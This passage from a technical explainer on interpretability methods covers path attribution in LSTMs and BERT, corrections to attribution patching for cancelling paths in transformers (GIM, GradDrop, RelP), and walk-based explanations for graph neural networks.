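The researchers also measured concentration, the pattern's contribution divided by the word's net attribution. Concentration isn't comparable with the LSTM shares, whose denominator is the sum of the positive contributions alone. In the example above, the path worth 4 has a concentration of 4/10 = 0.4, but its share of the positive total is only 4/16 = 0.25. If the last path contributed −15 instead of −6, the net attribution would be 1 and the concentration of the path worth 4 would rise to 4. A high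 concentration can therefore mean either that one pattern accounts for most of the influence or that positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

### When part of a model beats the whole

The researchers tested the patterns by keeping only the nodes in them and setting the other nodes to zero. On some tasks, the reduced model was more accurate than the original BERT.

This is less surprising given that the search looks for nodes that raise the score of the correct answer, and that the researchers kept patterns only from words that helped. Suppose the subject adds 5 to the score of the correct verb relative to the wrong one, and an attractor subtracts 6. The full model's total is −1, so it chooses the wrong verb. Keeping only the subject's contribution gives 5, so the model chooses the correct one. Similarly, the LSTM became more accurate when Lu and colleagues removed the second noun's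 main path.

High accuracy therefore shows that the selected nodes are useful for the task, but not that they reproduce what the model does. When the reduced model gets a sentence right that the full model gets wrong, it is a worse description of the full model. Because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the nodes, the test also can't show how well the same nodes would work on sentences with unknown answers.

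*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, uses separate measures for these two goals. One rewards parts that perform the task well. The other measures the distance between their preference for the correct answer and the full model's. The best score is zero, so a stronger preference than the full model's counts against them. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, suggest using this distance to explain a model's full procedure, including unwanted behavior.

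The values that replace the discarded activations also matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable changes in how researchers disable the rest of a network often change the results significantly. The LSTM experiment used average values and the BERT experiment used zeros, so comparing their accuracies doesn't show which model's paths are more complete.

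### What scores for words leave out

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score each input word, and finds that an LSTM's accuracy on agreement correlates with its ability to distinguish the subject from other nouns. Such scores can show that an attractor favors the wrong verb, but not where in the network its influence combines with the subject's.

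In the LSTM, the paths from both nouns follow the same kind of route and pass through the same two units in the second layer. The paths also suggested where to intervene. When Lu and colleagues blocked the second noun's main path, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor rose from 0.74 to 0.94. When both nouns were plural, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.91 because the second noun had been helping. In BERT, the paths show that the subject's number mostly stays at the subject's own position until late in the network, which a single score for the subject can't show.

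The route can also change while the behavior stays much the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed agreement during the training of Pythia-1b, a 16-layer transformer. The model's accuracy was 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end, after 143,000. Early on, two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important.

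In the final model, Yao and colleagues traced one route through 18 neurons and that head. Setting these components to their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing their activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number produced 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself.

The average preference, measured as a difference in log probability, grew only from 3.21 at step 2,000 to 3.48 at the end of training. Changing the subject's number reverses the preference, so the output changes by twice that amount. By completeness, integrated gradients from one form of the subject to the other would have given average totals of about 6.4 and 7.0, although the attention heads that contributed most were different at the two steps.

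## Paths that oppose each other in transformers

In the LSTM, the contributions that favored different verbs came from different words, so scoring each word separately distinguished them. But opposing paths can also start at the same component, in which case the gradient adds them into one number near zero and the component looks unimportant. In a transformer, this cancellation happens inside attention, and also between a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers.

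### Two ways to measure a component's effect

Activation patching measures a component's effect by intervening on it. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", but replaces the component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, such as "City: Beijing, Country:". All later steps recompute their results from the new value. If M(n) is the model's output score when the component has activation n, and n′ is its activation on the contrasting prompt, the effect is

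$$M(n') - M(n)$$

Every component needs its own run. *AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, where there are 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a linear estimate:

$$(n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial n}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. The estimate for a component can be small because the paths from it to the output cancel.

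### Why an attention score can have no gradient

In an attention layer, the match between a token's query and the key of token k is a score, a_k. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}$$

Let z be the model's output score and g_k its derivative with respect to the weight s_k. If the value vector of token k increases z, g_k is positive.

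Raising the score a_j affects z by two kinds of route. It raises the token's own weight, with a local derivative of s_j(1 − s_j). Because the weights must still add up to 1, it also lowers every other weight s_k, with a local derivative of −s_j s_k. Adding the routes gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1-s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\neq j} s_j s_k\, g_k$$

The other weights add up to 1 − s_j, so we can replace 1 − s_j with their sum and collect the terms:

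$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The derivative depends only on differences between the tokens' effects on the output. If the tokens that receive nearly all the weight have the same effect, the derivative is close to zero, because moving weight from one to another doesn't change the output.

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with three tokens whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Take the attention output itself as z, so that each g_k equals the token's value. The first token's score has two routes that matter:

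- Through its own weight: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = +0.25
- Through the second token's weight: −0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.25

The derivative is 0. Removing the first score doesn't change the output either, because the softmax shifts the first token's weight to the second token, which has the same value. Removing both scores shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Edin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) call this effect attention self-repair. They illustrate it with Judea Pearl's analogy of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither caused the death.

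Activation patching therefore also misses the effect if it changes one score at a time. The gradient correctly estimates the effect of changing a single score here, because both are zero.

Summing the contributions' absolute values would reveal the two routes, since |0.25| + |−0.25| = 0.5, but this sum depends on where the attention values are centered. Suppose we subtract 1 from all three values, making them 0, 0 and −1, and add 1 to the attention output afterward. The network still computes exactly the same function, because the attention weights sum to 1. Both routes now contribute 0, so the sum no longer reveals them. The tokens are still redundant, because redundancy is a property of the function, and the output still depends on the first two scores jointly.

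### When the effect occurs

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so Edin and colleagues prove an approximate version of the result. They call a token significant if its weight is above a small threshold ε, and assume that g is the same for all significant tokens. In the sum for a significant token j, the terms for the other significant tokens vanish because g_j − g_k = 0. Each remaining term has a weight of at most ε, so

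$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right| \;\le\; \epsilon\, s_j \sum_{k \text{ not significant}} |g_j - g_k|$$

The bound is small if there are few insignificant tokens, but a long prompt can have a thousand of them. For example, if two tokens have equal g and weights of 0.05 each, and a thousand others have weights of 0.0009 each, the assumption holds at ε = 0.01. But the thousand tokens together have 90% of the weight, and the derivative could be substantial.

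To look for self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues ranked attention weights by s_j g_j. Each attention head has one set of weights per token, and they kept the sets that contained at least one weight from the top 1%. They counted a set as self-repair if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and g varied little among these tokens (a standard deviation below 10% of the mean). Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These are a small fraction of all sets, since Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and therefore produces about 80,000 sets for a 78-token tweet.

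This count doesn't measure the combined weight of the significant tokens. The researchers' interventions are more direct evidence. In the cases they had identified, they removed the two largest scores separately and then together. The effect of removing both was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

### Flattening the softmax

Edin and colleagues leave the forward pass unchanged and modify the softmax's local derivatives in the backward pass. They divide the scores by a temperature T = 2, recompute the softmax, and use the resulting weights in the derivative. A higher temperature makes the weights more even, so tokens that had almost no weight now contribute to the derivative. These tokens are less likely to have the same g as the tokens with the largest weights, so the differences in the formula no longer all vanish.

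Three tokens with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0 show what this does. The true weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. At T = 2, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The derivative for the first score rises from 0.0045 to 0.030. We can multiply these derivatives by the change in each score and compare the estimates with the real drop in the output:

| Change | True drop | Ordinary gradient | Softmax at T = 2 |
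|---|---|---|---|
| First score falls from 4 to 0 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| First and second scores both fall to 0 | 0.324 | 0.036 | 0.237 |

The changed gradient is much more accurate than the ordinary gradient for the joint change and much less accurate for the single one. Dividing its derivatives by T, as the chain rule would for a softmax with temperature, halves the last column but leaves the comparison the same. Cancellation hides each score's own contribution to the ordinary gradient. The softmax is also nearly flat at this point, so a tiny drop in both scores moves hardly any weight to the third token, and the ordinary gradient misses the joint change too.

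Edin and colleagues developed the technique by trial, looking for a good match with joint removals. They chose T = 2 using one model and two datasets, and no derivation leads to that value. The best temperature differed for each combination of model and dataset, and very high temperatures made the results worse.

### Benchmark results and the part that softmax plays

The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes two further changes to the backward pass. Transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard size before most steps, so shrinking one component's contribution enlarges all the others. GIM removes this effect from the gradient by treating the scaling factor as a constant. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, to avoid counting that input twice.

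Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the circuit benchmark MIB. They used it with edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections between components. The benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the highest-scoring connections. It measures the share of the full model's preference for the correct answer that each circuit recovers, then averages these shares. The average can exceed 1 because a circuit's preference can be stronger than the full model's.

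| Method | Performance (higher is better) | Distance from the full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had the best performance score in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task. It didn't bring circuits closer to the full model than integrated gradients did, so its advantage is in finding connections that favor the correct answer. Edin and colleagues object to the distance measure because it selects connections by absolute score, so a method that correctly finds harmful connections includes them in the circuit and gets a worse result.

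These scores don't show how much the softmax change contributes, so the researchers tested each modification on input tokens, which takes less computation. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how much the output changed. A larger change means the high-scoring tokens mattered more. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the plain gradient averaged 0.38 and GIM averaged 0.67.

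| Modification | Plain gradient with only this added | GIM with only this removed |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax at T = 2 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Constant scaling factor | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Halving at products | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The softmax change made almost no difference on average, although it helped in some cases. It helped slightly more on the reverse test, which removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, so a smaller change in the output is better. Leaving it out worsened the average on that test from 0.29 to 0.32, while leaving out either of the other modifications worsened it to at least 0.56. Attention self-repair does occur, but correcting for it doesn't explain most of GIM's advantage in these tests. Edin and colleagues expect improvements on input tokens to carry over to circuits, but they didn't repeat the comparison on circuits, where the softmax change may matter more.

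### Direct and indirect effects

The other kind of opposition arises between layers. Skip connections carry a component's output to the end of the model, and the contribution of this route alone is the component's direct effect. Later layers also take that output as input, which changes their own outputs and produces the indirect effect. As in a residual network, the gradient is a sum over paths, one for each set of later layers a path can pass through. The path that skips every later layer gives the direct effect, and the other paths sum to the indirect effect.

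Kramár and colleagues traced some of attribution patching's worst misses to this sum. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9. Activation patching gives the correct total of 1. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 11%, because the later layers are nonlinear, it gives a total of 10 − 9.99 = 0.01. This is a hundred times too small, because the error of 0.99 is nearly as large as the true total.

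Unlike in attention self-repair, replacing the component here changes the output. Activation patching detects the change, but the gradient estimate is wrong.

To check the diagnosis, Kramár and colleagues measured the ratio of direct to total effect, ignoring signs, for neurons in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Two important neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. If a neuron's direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 5.35 means that its indirect effect is −4.35 times the total, so overstating the indirect effect by 23% would reduce the estimated total to zero. At a ratio of 12.2, overstating it by 9% would do the same.

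A third badly underestimated neuron had no direct effect, so opposition between direct and indirect effects can't explain the underestimate. Its indirect paths might have opposed each other, though. The three neurons support the diagnosis for one pair of prompts, but they don't show how common the problem is.

### Blocking one layer at a time

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. In each pass, it sets the gradient to zero at one layer's output, which removes every path through that layer and leaves the others unchanged. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its original value while the component changes. If Î_ℓ is the attribution patching estimate with layer ℓ blocked, the final score is

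$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat I_\ell\right|$$

The sum has L terms, but blocking the component's own layer removes all of its paths and gives zero, so the divisor is L − 1.

Take the component with estimated effects of 10 and −9.99, and suppose that it is in layer 5 of a 12-layer model and that its whole indirect effect runs through layer 8:

1. Blocking layer 5 gives 0.
2. Blocking layer 8 removes the indirect effect and gives 10.
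3. Blocking any of the other ten layers changes nothing and gives 0.01.

The score is (0 + 10 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.92, which happens to be close to the true effect of 1. In a 36-layer model, the same component would get 0.30, because more of the passes leave the cancellation in place. GradDrop keeps the cancellation from hiding the component, but it doesn't measure the component's effect accurately. That suits Kramár and colleagues' procedure, which uses the estimates to rank components and then checks the top ones with activation patching. Ranking a component too high only adds one unnecessary run, but a component ranked too low may never be checked.

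The absolute values have to come after each blocked pass and before the average, because otherwise positive and negative results from different passes could cancel again. The score can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of the path terms in the layer expansion, so it stays moderate unless there is a lot of cancellation. It also can't fall far below the original estimate if only a few later layers affect the component's contribution.

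GradDrop separates paths only if they use different layers, so some cancellation remains. If a component contributes +10 through one attention head and −10 through another head in the same layer, blocking that layer removes both contributions, and blocking any other layer leaves both to cancel.

The method needs L backward passes instead of one, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves that computation. On single pairs of prompts, it missed either fewer important components than attribution patching or the same number. The benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because a component's effects that nearly cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. For neurons, they recommend plain attribution patching in that setting.

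A different repair for queries and keys calculates the new attention weights exactly, instead of estimating them from the softmax's slope, and treats only the rest of the model as linear. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompts, it accounted for more of the improvement in attention components than GradDrop did.

In the example with scores of 4, 4 and 0, this repair correctly gives 0.009 when a new key lowers only the first score and 0.324 when a new query lowers the first two. It finds the joint effect if the intervention changes the scores together, so it needs no assumption about which scores change.

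### What later methods have kept

Researchers still use attribution patching for a first pass over the components, but many have chosen other corrections. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which studies how adding a vector to a model's activations changes its refusals, uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient between the two prompts, which can recover a joint effect that the gradient at one end misses. If both scores in the example fall steadily from 4 to 0, their attributions add up to 0.324 by completeness, and each is half of that by symmetry.

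*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which treat attention weights and scaling factors as constants. It needs only one backward pass. On 100 pairs of prompts that test whether the model can identify which of two people receives an object, its scores for the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large correlated at 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP changes several parts of the backward pass at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing cancellation.

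Holding the attention weights constant removes both opposing paths through the softmax, along with every other path through queries and keys. Edin and colleagues object that this may discard crucial information. A component that determines where a head attends, but contributes nothing to what the head copies, gets no attribution for that effect.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, keep the query and key routes but give them, together with the value route, weights that add up to 1. Their term for the softmax multiplies a token's attention weight by the difference between its value and the head's average value. This is the same quantity as in the softmax derivation, since

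$$s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k(g_j-g_k) = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

Two tokens that have equal values and share all the attention therefore still get zero attribution through their keys. They can get attribution from the method only through their values.

Another approach keeps the gradient unchanged and corrects the estimates afterward. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components, take the median error of attribution patching on them, and add it to the estimates for the rest. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. One shared correction can't single out a neuron whose effects cancel. With measurements from earlier prompts, the method can learn a separate correction for each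 component, which reduced the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%. This works for errors that recur across prompts, but errors caused by cancellation often don't recur.

*Matryoshka attribution* learns the scores instead of repairing a gradient. It was tested on a Llama model answering school science questions, with whole attention heads and feedforward layers as the components. It reached 3.29 on MIB's performance measure, compared with 1.12 for integrated gradients. Both methods used about 2,000 backward passes, whereas attribution patching is attractive because it needs only one.

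### Is a gradient near zero wrong?

The main objection to changing the gradient is that a value near zero may be correct. In the example with scores of 4, 4 and 0, raising the first score by 0.1 changes the output by only 0.00045, as the ordinary gradient predicts. The gradient is also correct for small enough changes to a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The ordinary gradient is therefore a better measure of the model's sensitivity to small changes than any of the modified ones.

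The modified scores answer other questions:

| Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| GIM's softmax at T = 2 | The rough effect of changing several attention scores together |
| Exact recalculation of attention weights | The effect of replacing one query or key, with the rest of the model treated as linear |
| GradDrop | The average size of a component's estimated effect when one layer can't respond |
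| *RelP* | The effect of replacing a component while attention weights and scaling factors stay fixed |

Each pass of GradDrop uses the true derivative of a network with one layer's output frozen. The temperature change is harder to interpret because it combines the original activations with slopes from a flatter softmax. The result generally isn't the derivative of the original network or of one that runs at T = 2 throughout.

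Edin and colleagues agree that the right gradient depends on the causal question. Their method assumes that a change always affects all the attention scores that can compensate for each other, and they call this assumption naive. A change in an early layer might affect all of these scores or only one, and the number of routes to check grows exponentially with depth.

Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM estimates the effect of replacing a single attention head, which it wasn't designed to do. It was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the task with two people and an object, its error for the five most important heads was 55% of the range of true effects, compared with 18% for attribution patching. This is compatible with GIM's success on MIB, which tests a circuit by removing everything outside it at once. Components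 that can replace each other then disappear together, so a score for joint effects is more useful than an accurate score for each component alone.

The two kinds of opposition also need different checks. If GradDrop gives a neuron a high score, a researcher can check whether the neuron matters with one run of activation patching. Removing a single attention score isn't enough to check a high score from the flattened softmax, because self-repair would make the effect small even if that attention score mattered. The researcher has to remove the attention scores that compensate for each other as a group, and neither the ordinary gradient nor the modified one identifies them.

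## Using paths to explain a prediction

The corrections for cancellation still return one score for each component, while other methods return the paths themselves. Researchers have developed these methods furthest for graph neural networks, whose inputs already contain links that a path can follow.

A graph neural network keeps a vector for each node, such as an atom in a molecule. Each layer updates a node's vector by adding up its neighbors' vectors, usually along with its own, and passing the sum through a small network. After a few layers, the model combines the vectors into a prediction. A walk is one route information can take through these layers. It lists one node for the input and one for each layer, and it may stay at a node or return to it. Each step carries a whole vector, so walks are node-level paths.

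### Same node scores, different walks

Suppose two atoms, A and B, share a bond and each has the value 1. One single-layer network gives each atom's own value a weight of 4 and its neighbor's value a weight of 0. Another swaps these two weights. Both networks add the results for the two atoms and output 8.

| | Network using own values | Network using neighbors' values |
|---|---|---|
| Walk A → A | 4 | 0 |
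| Walk A → B | 0 | 4 |
| Walk B → A | 0 | 4 |
| Walk B → B | 4 | 0 |
| Score for A (walks from A) | 4 | 4 |
| Score for B (walks from B) | 4 | 4 |
| Output after cutting the bond | 8 | 0 |

The node scores are identical, but only the walks reveal that the second prediction depends entirely on the bond.

Scores for links would distinguish these two networks, but they don't show which links are used together. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a congested crossing with two roads leading in and two leading out. High scores for all four roads don't show which exit the cars from each entrance take, and a planner needs to know that to build an overpass in the right place.

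Link scores can also count a walk twice. Take a two-layer network that adds each atom's value to its neighbor's in both layers and reads its output from A. Four walks end at A, and each contributes 1:

- A → A → A
- B → A → A
- B → B → A
- A → B → A

Cutting the bond leaves only A → A → A, so the output falls from 4 to 1. The derivative with respect to the bond's strength is 4 rather than 3, because A → B → A crosses the bond twice. He and Mishne score each link separately in each layer and prove that, in a linear network, this score equals the change in output when the link is removed from that layer alone. In a nonlinear network, removing a link can switch neurons on or off, so the score can differ from the change in output.

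### Relevance in place of derivatives

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score walks with a method called GNN-LRP. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then divides those shares again, until it reaches the input. A number's share is its relevance. GNN-LRP follows only the shares that stay on one walk:

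1. Take the relevance of the walk's last node.
2. Divide the relevance of each number in that node's vector among all the numbers that feed it, in proportion to what each one added.
3. Keep the shares that go to the previous node on the walk, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat down to the input, and add up what remains.

If j is a number in node J's vector, and the walk goes from J to K, the relevance that reaches j is

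$$R_{jK\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{I}\sum_{i \in I} \lambda_{IK}\,h_i\,\hat w_{ik}}\;R_{k\ldots} \qquad\qquad \hat w = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

Here h_j is the value of j, w_jk is the weight from j to k, and λ_JK is the strength of the link between nodes J and K. The denominator sums the contributions to k from every node I. The parameter γ gives extra weight to positive contributions.

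For example, suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives +3 from one input and −2 from another. With γ = 0, their shares are 3/1 = 3 and −2/1 = −2. With γ = 1, the +3 counts as 6, and the shares become 6/4 = 1.5 and −2/4 = −0.5. Both pairs add to 1, but the cancellation ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although nothing in the network has changed. Relevance with a positive γ therefore does not reliably measure how strongly paths oppose each other.

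In a ReLU network without bias terms, setting γ = 0 makes a walk's relevance equal to input times gradient along that walk. Schnake and colleagues prefer a positive γ because gradients become noisy in deep networks. They also show that summing the relevance of all walks that start at a node gives the same node score as an earlier method that applies relevance propagation directly to nodes. A reader can therefore compute node scores from walk relevances, but not the reverse.

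### Walks against node scores

To compare explanations, Schnake and colleagues used each one to predict the output for a part of the graph. The prediction from node scores is the sum over the nodes in that part, and the prediction from walks is the sum over the walks that use only links within it. In the two-atom network that uses neighbors' values, keeping only A gives an output of 0. The prediction from walks is also 0, but the prediction from A's node score is 4.

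One test started with an empty graph and added nodes in the order that should raise the output fastest. The other removed nodes in the order that should change the output least. The researchers averaged the output, or its change, over the sequence. They tested three designs of graph network on artificial graphs, and also used sentences drawn as grammatical trees, molecules, and images treated as grids of linked positions. The table gives results for adding nodes, where higher is better.

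| Model | Node scores from relevance | Walks from relevance | Walks from input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, GCN | 2.29 | 2.72 | 1.86 |
| Artificial graphs, GIN | 3.60 | 3.92 | 3.23 |
| Artificial graphs, spectral | 1.39 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 19.58 | 20.05 | 19.95 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 13.18 | 14.04 | 12.03 |

Walks scored by relevance propagation beat the matching node scores in all 14 comparisons across both tests, sometimes by small margins. Because both methods used the same propagation rule, this is good evidence that walks contain extra information about how the model responds to losing part of its input. The walks also beat GNNExplainer, which searches for the most informative links, in 11 of 12 comparisons.

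The rule for dividing relevance also mattered. Node scores from relevance beat walk scores from input times gradient in 6 of the 10 comparisons where the two rules differ, so the more detailed walk explanations weren't always more accurate.

These tests check sums of many walks, not the score of any single walk. Gui and colleagues point out that one walk can't be removed on its own, because removing a link in one layer removes every walk that crosses it there. Their method, FlowX, removes such links in random orders, divides the effects among the affected walks, and then trains the resulting scores further. They also object that GNN-LRP resembles input times gradient, a method they report fails a test of whether explanations change when the model's weights are randomized.

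Schnake and colleagues also used walks to look for faults and learned rules in the models:

- The sentiment model treated "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. Averaging walk scores over the whole dataset revealed a similar bias toward the name "Lewis".
- In a model that predicts the energy of molecules, walks along double and triple bonds contributed more than walks along single bonds, averaged over 1,000 molecules. This matches chemistry, although the model's input doesn't include bond types.
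- In an image that VGG-16 labels "dumbbell", walks from the dumbbell and from the arm holding it converged near the wrist in the last block of layers. Earlier blocks had detected the two separately.

The "Lewis" walk contains only one word, so word scores might have revealed that bias too. Walks are more useful in the dumbbell example, because a map of important pixels could highlight both the arm and the dumbbell but would not show the stage at which the network combines them.

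### Adding up the walks in part of a graph

An L-layer network applied to a graph with M nodes can have up to M^(L+1) walks, and GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for each. Two later algorithms, published in 2022 and 2023 and posted on arXiv in 2026, avoid listing the walks.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, calculate the total relevance of all walks that stay inside a chosen group of nodes. Their algorithm adds relevance wherever walks meet, as backpropagation adds derivatives, but leaves out every node outside the group. One backward pass gives the total, and the time grows in proportion to the number of layers. For groups of five nodes, the times on one set of artificial graphs were:

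| Layers | Adding walks one by one | One backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 5 | 6.1 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| 7 | 142 seconds | 0.010 seconds |

The same algorithm can include walks that leave the group. Each stage a walk spends outside multiplies its score by a discount α between 0 and 1, and walks that never touch the group don't count. With α = 0.5, a walk that spends two stages outside keeps a quarter of its score. Setting α to 0, which excludes walks that leave the group, worked best on artificial graphs, where everything outside the target pattern was random. On molecules and sentences, a positive α sometimes gave better results. With the best α for each method, the walk totals beat three simpler methods in 6 of 8 tests of adding or removing nodes. Xiong and colleagues leave how to choose α in practice to future work.

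### Finding the K strongest walks

A total for a group of atoms doesn't identify the walks behind it. The 2023 algorithm by Xiong and colleagues returns a list of the K strongest. It finds the first by max-product search on absolute values, which avoids the problem with negative numbers, and then divides up the remaining walks. Suppose the strongest walk is A → B → C. Every other walk belongs to exactly one of these groups:

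- walks that don't start at A
- walks that start at A but don't go to B next
- walks that start with A → B but don't end at C

The algorithm finds the strongest walk in each group, and the strongest of these is the second strongest overall. It then splits that walk's group in the same way and continues until it has K walks with positive relevance. Later searches reuse values stored during the first search, so they take much less computation.

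The search is exact for neuron-level walks, but the strongest of these may pass through different atoms than the strongest node-level walk, because many weak neuron-level walks can add up to a stronger node-level one. To search for node-level walks directly, Xiong and colleagues use an approximation that adds up the relevance over all the numbers in a node's vector before choosing the best continuation from that node. The choice is correct if the earlier part of the walk gives those numbers similar weight. They checked the results by listing every walk for ten inputs from each of four datasets. The approximate search was generally accurate when γ was at least 0.2, but inaccurate at γ = 0, the setting closest to the ordinary gradient.

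The most demanding test used simulated epidemics among 1,000 people. Two percent started out infected, and at each of four steps, every infected person passed the disease to each contact with probability 0.6. A four-layer network learned to predict who would be infected at the end. Its accuracy was 82.5%, close to the 83.1% of a predictor given the simulation's rules. The five strongest walks included the actual chain of infection 94% of the time, far more often than chains assembled from link scores did.

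This is strong evidence that the walks recover useful information about the epidemic. It is less direct evidence about the model, because Xiong and colleagues assumed that a well-trained model would rely on the true chain. They didn't test whether changing the model's calculation along that chain changed the prediction.

Finding the strongest walk took 0.14 seconds, and finding the top 1,000 took 86 seconds. Listing every walk would have taken more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

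However, a short list isn't always informative. In one artificial graph, the 54 strongest neuron-level walks had the same relevance to six decimal places. They passed through the same positions in the vectors of neighboring nodes, so a top-10 list would have shown ten nearly identical walks. In another graph, the 64 strongest walks were all negative, so keeping only positive walks would have hidden the strongest evidence against the prediction.

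### Pathway gradient

Paths can also improve ordinary pixel scores. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues select the neurons that matter most for one image and calculate the input gradient through those neurons alone. They call the selected set a "pathway", but it is a small network containing many paths.

They score each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the output's derivative with respect to it, or by integrated gradients applied to the neuron with a zero baseline. They then hold every unselected neuron at its current value, so the gradient is the sum of the contributions of all paths that use only selected neurons. A weakness of the derivative-based score is that a neuron whose onward paths cancel scores low and is dropped.

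An earlier approach looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the output. Khakzar and colleagues found that this can select neurons that were inactive on the original image, because removing one neuron can switch another on. To demonstrate the problem, they built a pruning procedure and applied it to VGG-16. About 69% of the neurons it kept had originally been inactive, compared with about 8% for an existing method with its best starting values. The contribution scores avoid this problem because an inactive neuron always scores zero.

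The same property makes the selected pathway locally linear. A ReLU network behaves linearly as long as no neuron switches on or off. Every selected neuron has a positive activation, so a small enough change to the image can't switch it off, and the frozen neurons can't switch at all. The gradient is therefore constant in some region around the image, though the proof doesn't guarantee that the region is large. An ordinary ReLU network also has such a region, possibly a tiny one, unless a neuron is exactly at its switching point.

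Khakzar and colleagues tested the resulting maps in three ways:

- They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned.
- They removed the pixels with the lowest scores first. The output changed considerably less than when they applied the same scoring methods directly to pixels.
- They removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network, to see whether it could still classify the images. The maps did as well as GradCAM, a standard method that produces coarse, smooth maps. After smoothing, they did better than every other method tested.

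The retraining test took 105 training runs, so the researchers used two smaller datasets instead of ImageNet. The results support using paths to calculate pixel scores, but the reader still gets only a map of the image, which doesn't show which neurons connected a highlighted pixel to the prediction.

### Can people use the paths?

People often prefer explanations made of paths. *PaGE-Link* (2023) asked people to choose the best of three explanations for why a model expected an author to like a particular paper. People chose the method's path-based explanation over two that selected important links in 79% of 340 responses. Random choice would have given about 33%.

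People's preferences may depend on how many paths they have to read. In the user study in *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders (extended version)* (2024), participants compared separate paths with a small graph summarizing them, and 79% of their choices favored the summary. These paths connected users to recommended items through known facts and past choices, not through a network's calculation, but the result still suggests that a long list of paths is a poor way to present an explanation.

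A high score also doesn't guarantee that a path makes sense to a person. *SalKG* (2021) scores paths through a network of everyday facts by how much they matter to a question-answering model. Ten people rated how well individual paths supported the model's answer. Paths with the highest, middle and lowest scores received similar ratings, with the middle ones rated slightly higher than the rest. The scores may still have been right about the model, which could have relied on facts that people found unhelpful. But the raters couldn't have told which paths mattered to the model by how useful the paths seemed.

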